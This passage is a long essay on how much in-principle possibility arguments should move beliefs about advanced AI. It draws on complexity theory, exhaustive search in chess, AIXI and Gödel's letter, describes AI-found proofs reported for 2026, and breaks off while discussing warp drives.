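# When in-principle possibility arguments should and shouldn't move beliefs about advanced AI

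## What it means for something to be possible in principle

An in-principle possibility argument starts from the claim that no law of logic, mathematics or physics rules a thing out, and offers that as a reason to expect it. Such arguments are common in debates about advanced AI. For example, some people argue that engineers can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most or all intellectual tasks that people can do, because human brains exist. Others argue that engineers can build machines that assemble products molecule by molecule because living cells exist, or that an AI can go on improving itself without limit because programs can edit programs. There are also impossibility arguments, which start from a proof that no machine could ever do some job and draw a conclusion about what AI will or won't become.

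The premises of in-principle possibility arguments are mostly true. It is less clear how much accepting them should change someone's beliefs about what will happen, how much it will cost and how soon it will come. That depends first on what "possible" means, and people use the word in at least seven senses.

| Level | What it takes | Everyday example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logically consistent | The description contains no contradiction | A car that runs for ever without fuel. Physics forbids it, but the story hangs together, unlike one about a married bachelor |
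| Physically possible | The laws of physics allow it, whatever it would cost and whether or not anyone knows how to do it | A dropped bag of rice whose grains land so as to spell your name |
| Computable | Some program always finishes with the answer, given unlimited time and memory | The best seating plan for 30 wedding guests. A program can score every plan, but there are about 2.7 × 10³² of them |
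| Tractable | The time and memory grow slowly enough with the size of the problem to be usable | Putting the same guest list in alphabetical order |
| Reachable by a known route | Somebody knows a sequence of achievable steps from here to there | A soufflé, for a cook with a recipe. A restaurant's secret sauce plainly exists, and the cook has no route to it |
| Affordable | Somebody has the money, people and materials | A loft conversion. Any builder knows how, and the household may not have the money |
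| Achievable by a given date | The work fits into the time left | A new passport by Friday |

Something is practical when real people or machines have a way to achieve it within the period under discussion, using the resources they have. Computability and tractability apply only to problems of calculation, so they aren't relevant to a loft conversion. The list isn't strictly ordered either, because a bigger budget can bring a date forward. Still, most mistakes come from moving down the list without noticing, as when people agree that physics allows something and are soon discussing when it will arrive.

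### Examples, theorems and designs

The best evidence that a thing can exist is an existing example. Pigeons show that something heavier than air can fly. They also show that flight at that size can't need much power, since a pigeon flies on a handful of grain. But they don't show how much effort it takes to find a working design, as opposed to running one, or how to build an aircraft from wood and canvas.

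A mathematical proof can also establish that something exists without showing how to find it. In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by switching alone, and a theorem guarantees that every finite game has at least one. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) describes a 2006 result by Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, with improvements by Chen and Deng, on how hard it is to find one. Even for two players, the search is as hard as any problem in a large family whose solutions must exist for the same combinatorial reason. On assumptions that most complexity theorists accept, no fast general method exists. Aaronson adds that anyone who thinks the existence theorem matters to arguments about free markets should think the hardness theorem matters too.

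A claim that something is possible in principle can also rest on a detailed design for something nobody can build yet. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) uses the engineer Eric Drexler's term for this approach, "theoretical applied science", which means using simulation and established physical law to work out how a system would behave before the tools to make it exist. A good design includes figures for strength, speed or energy use, but it often leaves out how to make the first one. Bostrom concedes that the method won't always give a clear yes or no, though he thinks it is arguably the best there is. In *Constructor Theory*, the physicist David Deutsch (2012) criticises the debates around such proposals. He thinks those about controlled fusion, quantum computers and molecular assemblers have depended more on the participants' intuitions than on science, and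 he recalls that people once argued about aeroplanes and nuclear power in much the same way.

### What a proof of possibility does to an estimate

Whatever is practical is also possible. So the probability that a thing is practical splits into two factors:

P(practical) = P(possible) × P(practical given possible)

Call P(possible) the possibility factor and P(practical given possible) the practicality factor. An argument that proves possibility and nothing else can lift the possibility factor to 1 and no further, and it leaves the practicality factor where it was. It therefore multiplies the whole estimate by at most 1/P(possible). With a practicality factor of 0.4, the effect looks like this:

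| P(possible) before the proof | Estimate before | Estimate after | Multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.98 | 0.392 | 0.40 | 1.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.40 | 100 |

A possibility argument should greatly change the estimate of someone who thought the thing was probably impossible, and barely change the estimate of someone who already accepted that it was possible. In every case the estimate stops at 0.40. Many disputes probably go wrong because a speaker argues as if the audience gave the possibility a probability of 0.01, when most of the audience has put it at 0.98 for years.

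The arithmetic assumes that the argument bears only on possibility. The pigeon doesn't quite fit this assumption, because its diet is evidence about the resources required, and a real example will often shift the practicality factor slightly too. The calculation also needs to use one meaning of "possible" throughout. If someone has shown that a problem is tractable, and not merely computable, the remaining practicality factor is larger because it no longer has to cover the risk of intractability.

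Impossibility proofs have a stronger effect than possibility proofs. A sound one makes the possibility factor 0, so the whole product is 0 whatever the other factors are. But it rules out only exactly what it proves impossible. A proof that no program can answer every question of some kind without error doesn't rule out a program that answers most of them correctly.

If the practicality factor is 0.4, even a proof of possibility can't raise the estimate above 0.40, so going higher requires evidence about practicality. With the possibility factor at 0.98, raising the practicality factor from 0.4 to 0.7 increases the estimate from 0.392 to 0.686.

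Some of that evidence concerns cost, and it occasionally comes from physics. Deutsch considers turning hydrogen into gold, which no law of physics forbids but which would not be profitable. Making a mass M of gold from a smaller mass m of hydrogen takes at least (M − m)c² of energy. For one extra gram, that is about 9 × 10¹³ joules, or 25 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost $2.5 million at ten cents each. Deutsch presumes that any real device would need much more energy than this minimum.

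Evidence that a route to a technology is feasible must cover its hardest step, because nine easy steps don't help if nobody knows how to begin the tenth. The computing needed to find a program is easier to overlook. Aaronson relays a suggestion from the mathematician Gil Kalai that an efficient program that converses like a human being might exist, but that finding it would take an astronomical amount of computing. In that case, a computer could simulate the brain efficiently, but people might never be able to write the program.

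Partial successes are often the most useful evidence, because they test together whether the available resources are enough, whether a workable route exists and whether people can find it. How much they show depends on how fast the difficulty grows with scale. Suppose a team gets something working with 20 components and wants 200. If the work grows with the square of the number of components, the full job takes 100 times as much work. If the work doubles with each added component, the full job takes 2¹⁸⁰ times as much, or roughly 10⁵⁴, and the early success is very weak evidence that the team will reach 200.

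### Deutsch, Bostrom and Fodor

Deutsch would object to treating practicality as a separate hurdle. His general principle in *The Beginning of Infinity* is that anything the laws of nature do not forbid is "achievable, given the right knowledge" (quoted in the reader's notes *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*). He counts a task as possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it or on how well the performer could keep its ability to do so.

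The argument for the principle is that if some obstacle would defeat every attempt at a transformation, whatever anyone learned, then that regularity would itself be a law of nature, and physics would forbid the transformation. If physics permits a transformation, the only obstacles are therefore too little knowledge or too little wealth, which Deutsch calls parochial. In an interview with the website Edge, also titled *Constructor Theory*, Deutsch (2012) admitted that he finds himself grasping for a third category, of things that physics allows but people still can't do, and insisted that there isn't one.

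Deutsch's claim is hard to fault as a claim about what physics allows, largely because the phrase "given the right knowledge" covers all the difficult parts. He separates performing a task from the preliminaries of building the machine and gathering its materials, and he requires that for any possible task some chain of steps leads there from naturally occurring materials. But such a chain can exist without anyone knowing it. The version in his book covers transformations "in a given time with given resources", and the natural reading is that this time is counted from when the knowledge is available. Deutsch thinks nobody can put odds on how long the knowledge will take to find, because the discoveries that will shape the future don't exist yet. On his view, there is no number to estimate for the practicality factor. That seems too strong. Bostrom treats predictability as a matter of degree,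 and a record of costs and partial successes is surely some evidence.

Deutsch's view of AGI shows how little the principle implies about when AGI will arrive. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he wrote that AGI must be possible because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate anything physical objects do. He also wrote that the field had made no progress in its six decades. He found it plausible that a single idea was missing, but he didn't say when it would be found.

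In his technological completion conjecture, Bostrom predicts that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. He reasons that neglecting a technology only delays the capability, because instruments and general understanding keep improving until either an indirect route opens up or the neglected one becomes so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be consistent with physics but so hard to develop that it stays out of reach even after indefinitely long effort, or people might be able to develop it but never do so. He also allows that one can like the general idea without thinking the conjecture strictly true, and that obtaining a capability doesn't mean anyone will use it.

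The conjecture is that the practicality factor approaches 1 as the period grows without limit, which implies nothing about any particular century. Bostrom compares long-range prediction to guessing where a traveller will be, which may be very hard for one hour from now and easy for five hours from now. This is a fair defence of talking about the distant future, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know about the next twenty years.

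The philosopher Jerry Fodor had less patience with talk of this kind. In a 2005 reply to Pinker's *So How Does the Mind Work?*, he wrote, "Flying pigs are also possible in principle; possible in principle bakes no bread." Nobody doubts that flying pigs are possible in principle, and when the possibility factor is already near 1, an argument for possibility adds little. But the remark is unfair where possibility is in real doubt, because an argument that moves someone from 0.004 to 0.40 changes their belief substantially.

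Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) use Fodor's line as a motto in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They object that AI research moves from the theoretical possibility of explaining thought as computation, to the feasibility of building a thinking machine, to the claim that such a machine will inevitably arrive soon. In their terms, a problem is solvable in principle if it is computable and solvable in practice if it is tractable. (They also argue that producing human-level AI by machine learning is intractable, which is a much stronger and more contested claim.) Their distinction is useful, though we may still lack a method or the budget for solving a tractable problem.

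### Why efficiency matters

Aaronson's essay argues that how quickly a computable problem can be solved matters to philosophers as well as engineers. He concedes that philosophers needn't care about the difference between 10 seconds and 20. He is interested in gaps more like the one between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. Complexity theorists measure how the number of steps grows with the size n of the problem. They usually call a method efficient if some polynomial, such as n², bounds the number of steps, and inefficient if the number grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ. For n = 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

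Aaronson's most telling example for AI concerns the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person. Any conversation people could hold is finite, and Aaronson allows a generous 10²⁰ bits for it. In principle, a table could list every possible conversation up to that length, with a sensible next reply beside each. The table would not fit inside the observable universe, but it is finite, so a program that passes the test is computable. This follows so easily that computability can't be the interesting question, and any real obstacle must lie in the resources required. A sceptic could still maintain that no program much smaller than the table would pass. Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for this, and he thought mathematicians had little hope of proving it even if it were true.

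The same distinction matters in biology. Creationists often compare evolution to a tornado that assembles a 747 out of a junkyard. A tornado could do that in principle, but the expected number of tornadoes needed grows exponentially with the number of parts. Simulated evolution often finds interesting solutions in a number of steps that grows only polynomially. Both processes are possible, so possibility can't be what makes evolution a good explanation and the tornado a bad one.

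The distinction between what can be computed in principle and what can be computed quickly even helps explain what counts as knowing something. In 2011 the largest known prime number was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. The phrase "the next prime after that one" picks out exactly one number, which a simple program is sure to find eventually. Yet nobody would have accepted that phrase as a new record. Aaronson's explanation is that mathematicians had a fast method for writing out the digits of the record prime, and no comparably fast method that provably finds the next one.

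The distinction between polynomial and exponential is only a rough guide to which methods are practical, as Aaronson acknowledges. A method that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps is exponential, but it would beat a polynomial one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps at any size people care about. Complexity theory describes growth as n goes to infinity, and some of its central conjectures remain unproved, including P ≠ NP (roughly, that some puzzles whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve). Critics also complain that its theorems cover the worst case, meaning the hardest instances of a problem, when the instances met in practice may be much easier. Aaronson thinks this complaint has lost much of its force since the 1980s, because there is now a large body of work on average cases, but it is still worth checking whether it applies to a particular theorem.

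### Believing and preparing

People can sensibly prepare for things they don't expect. Deutsch's book gives a one in 250,000 chance each year of an asteroid impact so destructive that a typical person is far more likely to die in one than in an aeroplane crash. Nobody should expect that impact next year, but if it would do $100 trillion of damage, the expected loss is $400 million a year, and a programme that reliably prevented it would be worth that much annually. In general, preparation is worthwhile when its cost is less than the probability of the event times the loss times the share of the loss that preparation averts.

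Bostrom argues that preparing for the future depends partly on prediction. He quotes Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, who hold that preparation requires knowledge, attention to the present and resilient institutions, but not accurate forecasts. Bostrom answers that each of those three requirements relies in some way on prediction. For example, it is hard to judge which institutions will be resilient without some idea of what shocks they will face.

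A possibility argument can affect what people do even when it barely changes what they believe. If it raises the estimated probability of an outcome from 0.004 to 0.05, the outcome is still unlikely, but a precaution that looked like a waste of money may now be worth buying.

But the same reasoning justifies anything if you take it far enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, and Bostrom later told a version that goes roughly like this. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet, which holds £100, and promises to come back tomorrow with a magical reward. You put the odds that he is telling the truth at one in a trillion. He raises the reward to £1,000 trillion. The expected reward is now £1,000, ten times what he is asking for, and he can raise it again if you still hesitate.

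There are several ways to keep tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes from dominating a decision, but each has a drawback. One can ignore all probabilities below some threshold, but then a serious risk disappears from consideration if it is divided into enough small ones. One can cap the value of any outcome, but then all disasters beyond the cap count as equally bad. Or one can insist that the probability of a promised payoff fall at least as fast as the payoff grows, which is sensible for promises from strangers in the street but harder to defend as a general rule.

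Possibility arguments lend themselves to Pascal's muggings because, on their own, they guarantee only a probability above zero. Precaution can also support either side. Deutsch argues that nobody can be sure present knowledge and wealth are enough for the problems ahead, so the precautionary principle might equally require faster innovation. The asteroid differs from the mugger because scientists can estimate the rate of impacts from craters and counts of objects in space, whereas "one in a trillion" was just a way of saying "surely not". People insure their houses against less likely losses than one in a hundred, so a catastrophe with that probability isn't a mugging when there is some evidence behind it about cost, route or partial success.

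## Exhaustive search: chess, mathematical proof and 3-SAT

The easiest way to prove that a problem is computable is to describe a program that tries every option. If there are finitely many options and the program can check each one, it must eventually finish. This works for crosswords, chess and school timetables, and requires no understanding of any of them.

The running time of an exhaustive search sets an upper limit on a problem's difficulty. Concluding that nobody will ever solve the problem requires a lower limit, which is a proof that every method, including those nobody has thought of yet, takes at least a certain amount of time. Mathematicians have very few such proofs, but people often mistake the upper limit for an estimate and draw that conclusion from the astronomical number of options alone.

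### Chess and checkers

A game of chess has to end, so in principle a machine could follow every line of play to its end and work backwards to the best first move. In a 1950 paper on programming a computer to play chess, the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that there are about 1,000 possibilities for a move by White and a reply by Black, and that a typical game has 40 such pairs of moves. That makes 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, variations. A machine that checked a million of them every second would need about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years, while the universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old.

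Shannon also considered a dictionary that gives the right move for every position. Many variations pass through the same positions, so the dictionary would need only about 10⁴³ entries. Nobody could compile that either, but it is smaller than the first figure by a factor of 10⁷⁷, even though both methods try everything in the same game.

Checkers, or draughts, has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, which makes it small enough to search. Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta began trying to solve it in 1989, with dozens of computers running at a time, and announced in 2007 that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. The team examined only about 10¹⁴ positions, because a proof that one side can hold the draw needs only one good reply to each opposing move. If the same shortcut worked equally well for chess, the search would shrink from 10⁴³ positions to roughly 10²⁹. At 200 million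 positions a second, that would still take more than ten trillion years.

Computers became better than any human at chess without exhaustive search. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second. That is perhaps 30 billion in three minutes, a negligible share of 10⁴³. It looked a limited number of moves ahead and then scored the positions it reached with a formula for factors such as material and king safety. Shannon had proposed this approach in the same 1950 paper that gave the 10¹²⁰ figure.

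AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, searched far less. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional programs, examined about 60 million. In a 1,000-game match between them, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It made up for the smaller search with a neural network that judged positions and suggested moves. DeepMind trained the network on tens of millions of games that AlphaZero played against itself.

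Neither program solved chess, and nobody knows for certain whether perfect play leads to a draw. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved a rare lower limit on computing time, showing that perfect play in a version of chess on an n × n board takes time that grows exponentially with n. This didn't prevent a program from beating Kasparov, because the program only had to play better than he did on an ordinary board, not perfectly on ever larger ones.

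### A table of every conversation

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a conversational counterpart to Shannon's dictionary, a machine whose programmers have stored in it every sensible conversation short enough to type in an hour. When the judge in a Turing test types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that opens with the exchange so far and types the next line. It would pass an hour-long test, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. He concluded that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

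When critics objected that nobody could build the machine, Block replied that his argument needed only its logical possibility. That seems right, because he was attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means, and a consistent counterexample is enough to refute such a claim even if the machine is too large to build.

The physicist Roger Penrose held that human mathematicians can do things no computer can. Aaronson countered with his own table, which shows that passing the Turing test is a computable task. Penrose had already answered that a table could just as well list false theorems, and that it would list the right ones only by an absurd fluke. Aaronson thought this reply gave up the original challenge, which was to name something people can visibly do and computers can't. If critics have to look inside the machine to decide whether its answers count, they no longer have a test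 that computers fail. He suggested that Penrose would have done better to argue about the size of the table.

With an alphabet of 30 symbols, a table covering every possible text of 1,000 characters, roughly the length of a long paragraph, would have 30¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁷⁷, entries. Aaronson cites an upper bound of about 10¹²² bits for any process that anyone could observe, and a table covering texts of only 83 characters would have more entries than that. The 1,000-character table would still be too large if it left out the gibberish, as Block did. Shannon estimated that ordinary English carries about one bit of information per character, which leaves around 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, plausible texts of that length.

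Large language models now respond sensibly to texts many times longer than that, and the largest store roughly a few trillion numbers. So the size of the table did not show how large a program must be to hold a conversation.

### AIXI

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter applied exhaustive search to intelligence in general. His paper *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* describes an agent, now usually called AIXI, that works in cycles. In each cycle it acts, then receives an observation and a reward. To choose an action, it considers every computer program that could be generating what it observes, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length so that simpler explanations count for more. It then takes the action with the highest expected total future reward.

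If the agent's surroundings follow any computable rule, that rule is on the list, and experience gradually rules out the others. Hutter argues that no unbiased agent could be more intelligent than AIXI. He says its main drawback is that it is uncomputable, because there are infinitely many programs to consider and there is no general method for determining which of them will ever produce an output.

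Hutter therefore constructed a version with limits on time and length. Suppose that some program of at most l bits behaves intelligently enough while using at most t steps per cycle. Then another program can run every program of up to l bits for t steps and act on the best of their suggestions, which takes on the order of t × 2ˡ steps per cycle. Hutter compares the idea to monkeys at typewriters, one of whom eventually produces Shakespeare. The difficult part is identifying the best suggestion, so Hutter has each program rate its own, and the system considers only programs for which it has found a proof that they never overrate themselves.

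A 1,000-bit program would fit in a single text message, but there are about 10³⁰¹ programs of that length, and a program that behaves intelligently is presumably much longer. Hutter describes 2ˡ as a "(very large but) constant multiplicative factor". It is constant because it doesn't grow as t grows, so theorists usually leave it out of their comparisons.

The bounded version is circular as an argument that AGI is possible, because its premise is that a short enough and fast enough intelligent program exists. Hutter openly makes this assumption and calls it the very basis of AI. He adds a complete method for matching that program, if it exists, without knowing what it is, but the method requires more computation than anyone could supply.

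Defenders of AIXI mostly value it as a definition. Hutter uses "formal solution" to mean a rigorous mathematical definition that uniquely specifies the solution. The full tree of variations provides such a definition for chess. Chess programmers never built the tree, but it defined what their programs were approximating. Joel Veness, Hutter and others later built a scaled-down approximation of AIXI that learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a small version of Pac-Man from experience alone. The theory was useful there, but it had little influence on today's leading AI systems, which came from training large neural networks.

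### Gödel's letter and the proofs of 2026

In 1956 the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann about searching for proofs by machine. He and others had shown in the 1930s that no program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. In the letter he asked about deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols, where n is a given number.

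That problem is computable, because a program can write out every string of n symbols and check whether any of them is a valid proof. If each symbol is a 0 or a 1, there are 2ⁿ strings. Aaronson writes that for n = 1,000, the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before a computer gets through them. 1,000 bits is only about 125 characters of ordinary text, while proofs of important theorems often run to dozens of pages.

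Gödel saw that nobody had ruled out a much faster method. If a machine needed only about Kn or Kn² steps, for some fixed number K, he thought it could entirely replace mathematicians' mental effort on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. Mathematicians could choose n large enough that, if the machine found nothing, there would be no point in thinking more about the problem. If any fixed power of n is allowed in place of n², Gödel's question becomes P versus NP, which is still open.

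For decades, theorists treated P = NP as the condition for automating mathematics. When the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven problems in 2000, complexity theorists joked that a proof of P = NP would win $7 million, since the resulting method could solve the other six. Most of them also believed that P ≠ NP, but that would not imply that machines could never do much of a mathematician's work.

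In 2026 AI systems did a great deal of mathematics without any such method. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (2026) that, if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had advanced more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. One of the manuscripts proves the unique games conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to approximate well. On 20 November, according to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of internal Claude models. djbinder recalls that only a few years earlier people were mocking such models because they couldn't reliably multiply numbers.

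None of this came from working through strings of symbols in order. A language model has learned from a vast amount of existing mathematics which steps tend to lead somewhere, and it writes out arguments, notices when they fail and tries others. According to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of that result on 16 October with no human input, using 14 million tokens of output. A token is a word or piece of a word, about four characters long on average. An exhaustive search that wrote the same amount of text, with 30 symbols to choose from, would not have got through half the possible strings of five characters. (The comparison leaves out the cost of training the model, which was enormous but nothing like 2¹⁰⁰⁰.)

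Gödel's distinction between finding a proof and checking one also helped. Some of the new proofs exist in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step quickly. This matters because the proofs can be very strange. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the unique games conjecture for most of her career. Although there was a Lean proof, she found the paper impossible to read without an AI's help and called its central construction "some alien craziness".

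The new methods lack the guarantee that Gödel wanted. If an exhaustive search finds no proof of a given length, none exists, but an AI's failure to find a proof doesn't show whether there is one. Fortnow reports that OpenAI's system solved under 10% of the problems it was given, and that none of the results brings us closer to resolving P versus NP.

He goes further in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. "Optiland" is his name for a world that enjoys the benefits of P = NP and still has secure codes. In 2022 he called it a distant dream that an AI might fill in the details of one of his papers and verify the proofs. Within five years AI was finding the proofs, and he now asks what P = NP would let us do, apart from breaking codes, that we can't already do by other means. One possible answer, based on his own figure,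 is that a fast general method would also settle every problem among the remaining 90% that has a proof of reasonable length.

### A small improvement to 3SUM

Some of the theorems AI proved in 2026 are about what computers can do quickly. They overturned beliefs experts had held for decades, but so far they have made hardly any practical difference to the problems they concern.

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. A method taught in algorithms classes takes about n² steps, and for decades researchers improved on it only slightly. Many came to believe that no method could have an exponent below 2. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted this with a method that takes n^1.9992 steps, up to a constant factor. Within a week, according to the tracking site Big O Speedrun, a Lean-verified proof lowered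 the exponent to 1.962. The table shows how much these exponents would reduce the number of steps if the constant factors were all 1.

| Exponent | Steps at n = 10⁹, compared with n² | List length at which the steps halve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.9992 | 98.4% | About 10³⁷⁶ |
| 1.962 | 45% | About 84 million |

The first result would save less than 2% on a list of a billion numbers. The second would save more, but a constant factor of 3 would be enough to wipe out the gain at that size, and the constants won't be 1 because both methods rest on elaborate algebra. Still, the improvement from the first result to the second took days, so it would be rash to assume that the exponent will stay where it is.

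Experts had believed that 2 was the lowest possible exponent for 3SUM, largely because nobody had found a faster method. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a draft from two years earlier that gives this reason and acknowledges that it isn't mathematical evidence. The case for P ≠ NP is stronger, because a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give fast methods for all of them. According to the draft, 3SUM has no comparable theorem.

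The failures turned out to reflect how hard it was to find a method. Claude discovered the new algorithm by combining an algebraic identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981 with a procedure that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, both of which had been available for more than forty years. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success.

The result did change the theory a good deal. Researchers had spent years proving that a faster method for 3SUM would give faster methods for various other problems, and they took these links as evidence that all of the problems were hard. Those proofs now yield faster methods for the other problems. The paper also breaks the n³ barrier for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, with an exponent of 2.9995.

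### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Suppose a host has a list of conditions such as "Ann comes, or Bob stays away, or Carol comes". Each condition has three parts, and at least one must be true. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any guest list satisfies all the conditions. With n possible guests there are 2ⁿ guest lists, or about 10³⁰ for n = 100. The best methods known before October 2026 took roughly 1.31ⁿ steps, which is far fewer (around 10¹² for 100 guests) but still grows exponentially.

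In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that it always will be. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that for some fixed number c above zero, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest inputs. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic released its own soon afterwards. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's method. Apart from a factor that grows only polynomially, it is

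2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

for some constant C. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for any fixed c, and ETH is false.

But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is about 1.05 for a thousand variables, 0.90 for a billion and 0.46 for 10¹⁰⁰. The older methods have an exponent of about 0.39n, so they would be faster at all these sizes even if C were 1.

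In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the original paper's settings to calculate when the algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. For the version that achieves the stated running time, this happens only when the variables and clauses number at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹, which has more than 39,000 digits. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so on any input that fits in a computer's memory, the algorithm tries every option.

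*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) does a similar calculation for Anthropic's method. The method's proven running time beats the best older methods once the number of variables reaches an estimated 2 to the power of 2.2 trillion. Majdoddin, working with Claude models, improved the analysis and lowered this to 2 to the power of 8.6 billion, a number with about 2.6 billion digits. Majdoddin also estimates that no algorithm in a broad family containing Anthropic's can beat the older methods below about 2 to the power of 6,000 variables, so better constants won't close the gap. A usable method would need a different kind of construction, and nobody has one.

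The refutation doesn't help with many other hard problems even in theory. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

It also overturned less theory than some of the headlines suggested. Researchers had used ETH to derive hundreds of results of the form "if ETH is true, this problem takes at least so long". *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of these survive, with a very slightly smaller exponent, under a weaker hypothesis that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. That hypothesis rules out methods that take 2^(L^0.99) steps on inputs of length L, or the same with any other fixed power below 1. The new algorithms are far slower than that. But the 1990 hypothesis is also unproved, and since October 2026 it is less reassuring that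 nobody has refuted it. Brunner and colleagues seem to agree, since they include a "line of succession" of still weaker hypotheses in case it is refuted.

### What SAT solvers could already do

Engineers solved enormous SAT problems for decades while theorists thought the worst case was intractable. Chip designers use SAT solvers to check that two circuits always behave the same way, and some package managers use them to work out which versions of programs can run together. Industrial problems can have millions of variables, and even one million variables have about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ possible assignments.

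The main method, conflict-driven clause learning, dates from the 1990s. The solver guesses a value for one variable and works out what other values that forces. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the guesses that caused it, adds a condition that forbids that combination, and backtracks. If the new condition involves 20 variables, it eliminates one in every 2²⁰ assignments. In a problem with a million variables, a single contradiction lets the solver rule out 2⁹⁹⁹⁹⁸⁰ assignments without checking them individually.

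This didn't conflict with ETH, which was a claim about the hardest inputs. Problems that come from circuits and software tend to have a lot of structure, which a solver can exploit even if no one has described it in advance. Fortnow expects that the algorithms from October 2026 will never beat conflict-driven clause learning in practice. The theorem changed what is possible in principle, but it has almost nothing to do with the programs people use to solve these problems.

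SAT solvers can even rule out every possibility without trying each one. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether one could colour each whole number from 1 to 7,825 red or blue so that no three numbers a, b and c with a² + b² = c² all had the same colour. There are 2⁷⁸²⁵, or more than 10²³⁵⁵, colourings. A solver running on 800 processor cores proved in about two days that none of them works.

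Yet the same method can fail on a much smaller problem, such as whether 20 pigeons can fit into 19 holes with no sharing. The usual encoding has only 380 variables, but in 1985 Armin Haken proved that the form of reasoning used by basic solvers of this type needs exponentially many steps as the number of pigeons grows. With 20 pigeons, such a solver will in practice never finish, while a child who can count answers at once. The number of assignments wouldn't have predicted which of these problems was easy. Haken's theorem sets a true lower limit, but only for one way of reasoning about pigeons, and a proof that one method is hopeless doesn't show that the goal is out of reach.

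## Warp drives, nuclear chain reactions and quantum computers

A solution to the equations of physics doesn't prove that engineers could one day build what it describes, though people often treat it as proof. Warp drives, nuclear chain reactions and quantum computers all began as ideas that known physics seemed to allow. A reactor was running nine years after someone thought of the chain reaction, and quantum computers have been getting closer for three decades, but nobody is any nearer to building a warp drive. Much of the difference comes from whether the idea gave experimenters something to measure.

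### Warp drives

In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, nothing can overtake a nearby beam of light, but space itself can expand at any speed. This expansion already carries some distant galaxies away from us faster than light. Alcubierre (1994), in *The warp drive*, showed how a spaceship might use this effect. The ship sits in a bubble of flat space, while space contracts in front of the bubble and expands behind it. The crew feel no acceleration, and their clocks keep time with clocks at home. A trip to a star at distance D takes about 2√(D/a), where a is the bubble's acceleration, and the geometry puts no limit on a.

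If the speed of light is 1, a single line describes the whole spacetime:

ds² = −dt² + (dx − v f dt)² + dy² + dz²

Here ds² is the squared separation between two nearby events, v is the bubble's speed, and f is a function that is close to 1 inside the bubble and falls to 0 outside it. If f were 0 everywhere, the formula would describe ordinary empty space.

Einstein's equations relate the curvature of spacetime to matter and energy. Physicists normally choose the matter and solve difficult differential equations to find the curvature. Alcubierre instead chose the geometry he wanted and worked out what matter would produce it, which takes only differentiation and always gives an answer.

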